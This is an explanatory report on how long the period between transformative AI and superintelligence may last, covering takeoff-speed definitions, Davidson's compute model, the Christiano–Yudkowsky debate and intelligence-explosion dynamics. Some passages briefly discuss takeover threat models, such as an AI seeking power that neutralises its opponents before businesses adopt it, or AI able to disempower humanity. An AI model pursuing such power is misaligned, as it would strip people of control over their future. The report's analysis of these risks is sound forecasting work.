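# Deployment speed and the length of the period between transformative AI and superintelligence

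## What the question is and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is AI that could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did if people used it wherever it was profitable. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans, and large human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters' estimates of the time between the two range from months to decades. The length of this period limits how far transformative AI can spread through the economy before superintelligence arrives. It is also relevant to the dispute over how quickly AI companies should put their systems into wide use.

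### Two paths to superintelligence

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several ways the coming years could go. This report considers the range between two of them. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off a loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Superintelligence then arrives suddenly, in a world much like the present one. In a "turbocharged economy", AI systems first take on increasingly large tasks across many industries. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people, and the intelligence explosion begins only later.

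People who work on AI safety would prepare differently for each scenario. If the explosion is going to be silent, Forethought thinks it is especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps worth preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other problems that AI raises could wait, because superintelligent systems could help with them, provided those systems are safe. In the turbocharged economy, society learns by trial and error how to handle AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) of roughly human ability, so early work on technical and legal rules for them has years to prove useful.

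In a silent explosion, governments would face superintelligence with institutions much like today's. In a turbocharged economy, AI would already be a major political issue by the time superintelligence arrived, officials might be struggling to keep up with industry, and quite different groups might hold power. Workers would have little warning of a silent explosion, because their jobs would change little beforehand. In a turbocharged economy, large numbers of them would lose their jobs and the number of billionaires would grow before superintelligence existed.

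Forethought doubts that it makes sense to plan only for the silent path. Present systems already seem close to being able to drive large changes, technology rarely advances in big jumps, and people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. The opposing case is that progress may be too fast for anything else to spread first, and that the few people who prepare for a silent explosion could have an outsized influence on it. These arguments rest on general patterns, and the essay gives no probabilities for the paths. It also does not treat the turbocharged economy as safe, since years of upheaval could leave a society richer and more experienced with AI, or with mass unemployment and new weapons.

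How much the economy speeds up between transformative AI and superintelligence depends on how fast businesses adopt AI, as well as on how long the period lasts. Ten years could bring fairly little change if adoption is slow enough, while two years of very fast adoption could change a great deal. Forecasters therefore need separate terms for what AI can do and what people do with it.

### The terms

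The definition of transformative AI given above is conditional, because the word "if" makes it depend on what a system could do, however people have used it so far. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also uses a conditional definition but sets a much higher bar, requiring machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans and would, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. Other definitions depend on the change that AI actually causes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, traces one of these to Holden Karnofsky in 2016. Under that definition, transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Defining it by its effects is awkward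 for the present question, because the period before superintelligence would then begin only once the technology had spread, and the forecaster wants to know how far it spreads during that period.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at a human level. Transformative AI can come before AGI, since a system could transform the economy and still fail at a lot of human work. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the level for AGI at median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are.

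Their bar for superintelligence is far higher, and it excludes programs such as AlphaGo, which surpassed people at a single board game. As a rough scale, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

The interval is the time from the first transformative AI to the first superintelligence, though neither has a precise starting point. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers cannot say exactly which step took them into the cloud, but it still made sense to pack ropes for it. Ord adds that such concepts are most useful when the transition is far off and least useful during it.

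Deployment means that a developer makes a system available for use, inside the company or to the public. It can be partial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply. Diffusion, or adoption, is the spread of a technology into actual use, including the reorganisation of work needed to benefit from it. A company can deploy a model in a day, but a hospital that buys access may need years to change its records, staffing and rules on liability.

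Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, draws a matching distinction between capability takeoff and impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI abilities rise around and beyond human level. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effects on the world rise, which also depends on deployment and diffusion. Davidson guessed that about three years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks. Deployment would take longer because new technologies usually spread slowly, the workers and organisations that AI would replace will resist it, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions.

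Davidson held this view only weakly. Developers might keep their best systems for their own research and then release superhuman ones all at once, which could make the effects rise very suddenly. The view also assumes that the AI does what people want, since an AI trying to disempower humanity would not wait for customers to adopt it.

Much apparent disagreement between forecasters comes from mixing these things up. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They also suggest that safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have access to it, while labour and education policy can follow changes in the economy.

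Earlier AI systems continue to diffuse after someone builds a superintelligence, because it also needs time to reshape the economy. The time available for diffusion is therefore the interval between transformative AI and superintelligence, plus the delay before superintelligence dominates the economy. That delay depends on how fast the economy grows once superintelligence exists.

### Growth rates and doubling times

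An economy that grows at a rate g each year is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

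Rich countries normally grow at roughly 2% a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years at that pace, but a poor one at high rates. At 100% growth it gives 0.7 years, when the correct answer is one year. An economy that doubles in T years has an annual growth rate of g = 2^(1/T) − 1, so one that doubles in four years grows at about 19% a year.

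The same arithmetic applies to the inputs of AI research. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months. AI abilities may grow more slowly. If each further gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute yields only linear progress.

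### The order of the forecaster's task

A forecaster first has to define which abilities count as transformative and which count as superintelligence, because otherwise estimates can't be compared. Subtracting the published median date for one milestone from that for the other can give the wrong length for the period between them, since the dates often come from people who use the terms differently. Even for a single forecaster, the difference between the two median dates need not equal the median length of the period.

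It helps to make three estimates separately because they rest on different evidence. The first is the capability path, or how long AI takes to get from the starting point to superintelligence. The second is adoption, the share of the work earlier systems could profitably do that they are actually doing after one, five or ten years. The third is economic growth once superintelligence exists.

The forecaster then combines them. Suppose, for illustration, that the interval is three years and that earlier systems would need ten years, spreading at an even rate, to reach every use where they are profitable. Suppose also that superintelligence counts as dominant once the economy has doubled after its arrival. With this same capability forecast, how far the earlier systems spread before then depends on economic growth after superintelligence arrives. If the economy grows at 100% a year, it doubles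 in one year, so the earlier systems have four years in total and reach 40% of those uses. At 30% a year, they have 5.6 years and reach 56%. At 5%, they have about 17 years and finish spreading before superintelligence is dominant.

Adoption seldom proceeds at a constant rate, and none of these inputs is known precisely. Ord defines transformative AI partly by a doubling in the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median forecast for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Because the starting date alone is so uncertain, it is better to carry ranges through the calculation than to multiply best guesses.

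The remaining step is to change the speed of deployment and rerun the whole forecast. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a bare probability whether any action of theirs would change it. The rerun has to cover every estimate because faster deployment should help earlier systems spread but may also change how soon superintelligence arrives, for instance by bringing in money for research or taking up computers that researchers would otherwise use.

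### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now do original research in some fields, and the leading companies hold stronger models than they release. Anthropic reports that before their release in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely. A mathematician at Anthropic used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Even these models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field, so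 superintelligence has not arrived. But AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this for eleven weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

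Outsiders who date AI abilities by public releases will therefore date them too late. Public models are also getting harder to test, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR publication. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* judges that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. If transformative AI is defined by its effects, we can say with some confidence that the interval has not begun. It is much harder to say whether today's models, including the unreleased ones, would transform the economy if people used them wherever it was profitable.

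## Choosing where the period starts and ends

To measure the period, a forecaster needs one marker for its start and another for its end. Some use levels of AI ability, and others use changes in the size of the economy. Two forecasters who expect the same future can report periods that differ several-fold because they start counting at different points.

### Markers of ability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom started the period at human-level AI and ended it at superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a slow takeoff in Bostrom's terms takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Neither end of the period is precisely defined. AI's abilities are so uneven that "human level" could refer to many different dates. Bostrom also used two thresholds for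 superintelligence. The lower is AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field, and the higher, strong superintelligence, is AI that vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect.

Bostrom's count begins too late for anyone who wants to know what weaker systems do to the economy. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, starts from a hypothetical effect. She thinks of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable, according to the forecaster Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The world economy grows at around 3% a year, so the software would have to be capable of raising growth to roughly 30%. Slow adoption cannot delay the date when software meets this definition, because the definition doesn't require that people actually use it.

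*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), the full report behind the post of almost the same name, defines the count from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks more exactly. It weights each task by its economic value in 2020 and counts it if AI could "readily" automate it, meaning that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work needs. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars could take AI past 5%, and at 50% AI may already be transforming the economy.

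Davidson's period probably starts before Cotra's. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so automating 20% of the work would be worth around $10 trillion, or 10% of output. Even if businesses made that whole gain in a single year, on top of 3% ordinary growth, output would rise by only about 13%. The comparison is rough because it ignores any boost AI gives to research. But a forecaster who uses 20% automation to mark the start of transformative AI will tend to somewhat overestimate the period's length.

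The measured period also ends before superintelligence, at the point when AI could replace all human cognitive work at a professional level. Davidson guesses that superintelligence would follow in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. He reasons that AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software research more than tenfold, and that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year.

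The length of this last stretch depends on the definitions used. Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence and a lower one for AGI. Their superintelligence must beat experts who have only the technology of 2010, because experts without that limit might first build a superintelligence and have it do the task. They also considered a still higher bar, "human obsolescence", at which a large group of people could add nothing to the AI's results. AI that only matched experts at everything would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence. Because their two definitions are further apart than Davidson's, his guess of under a year doesn't carry over to them.

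Genewein and colleagues see intelligence as a continuum and do not think they need exact thresholds, but measuring the period in years requires them. AI progress may also be uneven, and if superintelligence must cover "virtually all" tasks, its date depends on whichever abilities AI gains last.

Some newer forecasts start the period with a milestone inside AI companies. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding (the "Automated Coder" milestone) and when it will be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An update three months later described the Automated Coder as the point when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By then, Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.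 The milestone is concrete, but outsiders cannot observe the company's preference, and most of the economy might look unchanged at that point.

### One forecaster, several answers

Davidson's probabilities show how much the marker matters. The table lists the chance that *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives of the period being shorter than each length, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. The training requirement is the amount of computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

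| Tasks AI could do, from 20% to 100% | Median training requirement | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the world economy | 10^36 FLOP | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research and development | 10^36 FLOP | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Cognitive tasks in the world economy | 10^31 FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The period is longer if it starts when AI can do 20% of AI research rather than 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it could probably do more than 20% of AI research, and progress would already have sped up.

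Lower training requirements change the figures by about as much in the other direction. If AGI is easier to train, the step from 20% to 100% is probably smaller too, and developers can cross much of it quickly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson made these estimates in 2023, when the model's median date for AGI was 2043. Within this framework, anyone who now expects AGI in a few years is assuming lower requirements, so the bottom row is a better guide for them than the three-year median. The length of the takeoff also depends on whether ability jumps suddenly. Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff under one year at about 15% if progress is continuous.

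The full report gives percentiles, in years, for Davidson's beliefs and for the results of a model that simulates investment in AI and the gradual automation of research.

| Percentile | Economy, model | Economy, Davidson | AI research, model | AI research, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
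| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

Davidson adjusted the model's results by eye to allow for jumps that the model cannot represent and for delays in training and deploying systems. The adjustment hardly changes the medians, but it makes very short and very long periods more likely. Within a single forecast, Davidson therefore estimates less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, about three years for the economy's cognitive tasks, and about five years for the tasks of AI research.

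### Markers of economic output

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output rather than AI abilities. *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubled. The test classifies a takeoff as slow or not, but doesn't measure how long it lasts. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could be over in a few years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale.

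AI could improve gradually and still fail this test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and one driven by everything else. The AI part grows faster but is so small at first that total output barely changes until it is about to overtake the rest.

A reply to that post works through the arithmetic. Its writer must be Christiano, because he mentions having proposed the test and having given a fast takeoff a 30% chance at the time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also attributes the test to Christiano, along with odds of about one in three.

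Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 1 and let AI output, a, triple every year. The total doubles over the coming year when

3a + 1 = 2(a + 1)

which gives a = 1. The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI produces as much as people do, and it takes total output from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, or about 1.2% of human output, and the total was 1.012. Over those four years the economy grew 2/1.012 = 1.98 times. That falls just short of a doubling, and if human output had grown by even 1% a year, the takeoff would have counted as slow. AI can go from about 1% of human output to all of it in four years and still nearly meet the test.

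If AI output instead multiplies by k each year, the one-year doubling begins at a = 1/(k − 2), for k above 2. The result changes quickly with k:

| Yearly multiple of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85 times |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.50 times |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.12 times |

This model's result depends almost entirely on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year. When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought it was growing faster than that, and he had raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff to 40–50%. Most of that probability was on futures close to the boundary.

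People and AI currently complement each other, producing more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. This raises output earlier and makes a slow takeoff more likely. Christiano saw perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity, the difference between short and long tasks, would be enough for an unambiguously slow takeoff. Factories and computers also take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers does not double their results. But AI systems might mostly do AI research, and progress could then accelerate once they matched the work of millions of people, long before they matched billions.

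Another commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, because the steps that people still do limit how much a mixed team can gain. They said a slow takeoff would be likely if this was wrong. Christiano also accepted that a takeoff might be fast on one measure of output and slow on another, depending on how much AI research counts toward each.

### The case against GDP

Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, is what matters for that risk, and that GDP is the wrong thing to measure. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two require different AI abilities and follow after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them at the same time. An AI seeking power would only have to neutralise its opponents, which might take less time than businesses need to adopt a new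 product.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. World economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850.

Kokotajlo also describes two futures that Christiano's test would misclassify. In one, people have years of warning from profitable weaker systems, but those systems spread so slowly that world growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%, which would count as fast under the test. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to overcome its opposition but too expensive to transform the economy at once, so world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the test would classify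 this future as slow. Kokotajlo held the view lightly and accepted that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

GDP can also hide large differences in AI's ability. If AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of what it did before, and if AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50%.

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through Christiano's essay line by line and then debated it with him. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI killed everyone. He argued that much of the economy is limited more by the need for permission than by a lack of intelligence. For example, scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then wait far longer for approval to sell it. In his view, weaker AI would meet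 the same barriers, and AI that could get past them would already be dangerous enough to end the world.

Yudkowsky also argued that a system can have most of the ingredients of a later one without having much of its effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of their impact. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows if it is 1.001 times the size.

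Christiano had argued in the essay that chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution did not select them for usefulness, whereas developers will push for usefulness from the start. Yudkowsky answered that a small evolutionary change had still made a brain far more general, so developers might find such a change too. In the debate, Christiano predicted that AI would improve step by step in each field, and that around the time it matched human output, its impact would take about a year to double, rather than weeks. He argued that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have finished first. He also argued that large leaps mostly happen where few people have invested, and he expected trillions of dollars to go into AI beforehand.

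Christiano doubted that every country would use regulation to stop people from building factories, robots and solar panels, and thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky did not rule out such growth but agreed that it would look much more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's own.

Forecasters can check the conditions that Christiano's argument depends on. A sudden takeoff would be likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then abruptly started. The argument would also weaken if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky's position is harder to check because it allows almost any amount of AI revenue before the end. Growing revenue counts somewhat in Christiano's favour, since only his view required it.

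Kokotajlo's narrower point holds up better than Yudkowsky's forecast. Even if AI abilities rise smoothly, weaker systems may not have time to double the world economy if superintelligence arrives only a few years later. Christiano told Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and raise growth before far better versions arrived. This claim is about adoption, so evidence about AI abilities alone cannot settle it.

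### Historical precedents

Christiano meant his test to define a fast takeoff as one faster than anything in the historical record. AI Impacts checked this by looking for times when world output doubled in n years without having already doubled in 4n years or fewer. It found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and apparently no earlier doubling had taken 24,000 years or less. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 came close, but an earlier doubling had been quick enough to disqualify it. The industrial revolution did not qualify either.

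The evidence is thin. Most of the figures come from a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and the early ones are largely population estimates combined with an assumption of roughly constant output per person. For the older acceleration, AI Impacts extrapolated from sparse records to estimate that the previous doubling took around 45,000 years or more. Christiano expects better data to make both accelerations look more gradual, but accepts that a fourfold change in doubling time would still not look extraordinary. A fast takeoff by this test would therefore have precedents, but they unfolded over thousands of years, so they are weak evidence of whether businesses and governments could change that abruptly within a decade.

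### Which marker suits which purpose

For estimating how far earlier systems spread before superintelligence, the best starting point is a conditional threshold such as Cotra's, or somewhere between 20% and 50% on Davidson's scale. A start based on actual growth would count the speed of adoption twice. The period should end when an AI can outperform large organisations, since a system that only outperforms individuals may not displace everything built before it.

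For safety and security planning inside AI companies, it is better to start the period at a milestone in AI research, either the automation of 20% of its tasks or the Automated Coder. The period should also end earlier. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, and thinks it very likely could by 100%. A safety team that planned around Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence might therefore set its deadline too late.

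Measures of output suit decisions about tax, wages and public spending. One is Christiano's test. Another, which Davidson mentions, is the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Both are fairly easy to track but could come too late to serve as a warning. Bostrom's count is most useful for the last part of the period, for instance in judging whether researchers would have time to study an AGI before something far stronger replaced it.

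Anyone who quotes a length for the period should also give its start, end and main assumptions. For example, Davidson's median of three years applies to tasks in the world economy, and assumes that AGI arrives by 2100 and takes around 10^36 FLOP to train.

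## Estimating how long capabilities take to reach superintelligence

Forecasters usually estimate how long capabilities will take to get from transformative AI to superintelligence by dividing the extra effective compute needed to train superintelligence by the rate at which effective compute grows. AI that helps with research raises that rate along the way, and much of the disagreement about the length of the interval is about how much it will help.

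### The gap and the growth rate

Davidson used this method for the range from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks. His best guess is that training AI that automates 100% of these tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that automates 20%. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible, because the evidence is weak and conflicting.

Davidson guessed that two improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cross the gap. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, so the gap in training computation would be nearly 100,000-fold. Human brains suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. If that relationship held for much larger brains, one ten times larger would add about 120 points, probably enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times larger might need 100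 times as much computation to train. The gap could also be small if businesses find it hard to hand over only part of a job to AI, since AI good enough to be worth the trouble might be nearly good enough to do the whole job. But if the hardest tasks require training on projects that last months, the gap would be more than 100,000-fold.

At a constant pace, the crossing time depends on the size of the gap and the three yearly growth factors:

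years to cross the gap = log(gap) / log(hardware factor × investment factor × algorithm factor)

Genewein and colleagues give factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3, which multiply to roughly tenfold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes four years. If progress is three times as fast, effective compute grows a thousandfold a year and the crossing takes 16 months. The table shows how long it takes under other assumptions.

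| Assumption | Yearly growth | 10-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap | 100-million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment stops growing | 4.5 times | 1.5 years | 6.1 years | 12.2 years |
| All three trends continue | 10 times | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | 0.7 years | 3 years | 5.9 years |
| AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress only | 101 times | 0.5 years | 2 years | 4 years |
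| AI triples the pace of all three | 1,000 times | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

These figures are illustrative. They combine a gap and growth rates from different sources, and they assume a constant pace, which would not hold for years in reality. The 16-month figure also requires AI to speed up chip improvement and investment as much as it speeds up algorithms. If AI speeds up only algorithms, crossing the gap takes two years. The sixfold rate for algorithms comes from a newer estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues, who regard tenfold growth overall as conservative. The size of the gap affects the timeline more than any of these growth rates.

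Davidson expected slower growth. He thought that without any help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once developers could no longer increase the share of the world's chips that they put into one run. At those rates, a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years to cross. He cautiously assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for AGI doubled every 2.5 years, whereas at a threefold gain a year it doubles in under eight months. According to AI Futures Project, both computing power and algorithms have since advanced faster than his model assumed. With newer data, the model's median date for AGI moves from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

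### Adding AI's help with research

Davidson's simulation accounts for AI's contribution to its own progress by repeating the same steps for each short period. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses that to calculate the share of tasks AI can do. It then calculates how much research people and AI complete together, and how much this improves chips, algorithms and the economy that pays for them. The next period starts from the improved values.

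Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a research project. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the project's output. AI may also do far more of its half than people did, but the human half limits how much this helps. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, Davidson's formula multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)^3. The exponent of 3 reflects his guess about how much the tasks left to people limit the gains from the rest. Automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, automating half by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by a factor of 4 to 64.

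In the best-guess version of the simulation, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without AI's help and 5 years with it. The median falls to about 3 years across 10,000 runs with varying inputs, partly because the typical gap in those runs is only about 2,000-fold and partly because AI may be able to automate research more easily than other work. The simulation assumes that companies use each new AI in their research without delay. Davidson expects delays in AI research to be short, since it faces fewer regulations than products for the public and doesn't depend on winning over customers.

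Davidson's estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence relies on the same mechanism. With many copies of an AGI working on algorithms, he expects the first doubling of software efficiency to take a month or less. If later doublings took a month each, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. He notes that this might not happen if further gains had become much harder to find by then, or if researchers had to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. If AGI turned out to be very cheap to train, it might also arrive before there were enough chips to run many copies. He still expects superintelligence within a year, but he gives no estimate of how much effective compute separates it from AGI, which makes his forecast for this period harder to check than his forecast for the period before AGI.

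### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

Better AI does more research, but each new improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models weigh these two effects, using an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

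The ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of research adds more than enough AI labour for the next doubling if the ratio is above 1, and too little if it is below 1.

Small changes in how long each doubling takes relative to the one before can greatly change the total time. Suppose superintelligence is ten doublings away and the first takes two months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, all ten take six and a half months. If they all take equally long, the total is 20 months, and if each takes 1.2 times as long as the last, it is more than four years.

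AI Futures Project's forecasters measure doublings in how much AI speeds up research. They think the main driver will be research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the model behind their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the revised model, each takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. The doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old model.

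The returns condition determines whether software progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Without accelerating returns, the revised model can still produce a short interval, with superintelligence perhaps only a few years away, because companies also acquire more computers and automate more coding.

#### The time each round takes

The equation above treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A person or an AI has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity at a finite date if returns are above 1. With rounds, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and the size of the gain in each round hardly matters.

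In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which computing speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose chips double in speed every two years, and AI running on those chips takes over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if the doublings instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and the speed never becomes infinite.

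Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but better training methods take months to try out, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens generation times, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

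Superintelligence requires only a finite improvement, so the length of the interval depends more on how short a round of improvement can be than on when a curve would reach infinity. If it takes ten rounds, the first lasts six months, and each is half as long as the one before, the total is just under 12 months. If no round can take less than two months, the total is 25 months. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would help outsiders make this calculation. He also warns that progress can be dangerous even if it doesn't accelerate. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, the world would get a decade of human-paced progress every year.

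#### Testing the condition against recent data

The standard equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and instead models AI research as a range of tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Tadepalli holds the stock of computers and the number of human researchers fixed.

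In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster and faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce does not grow.

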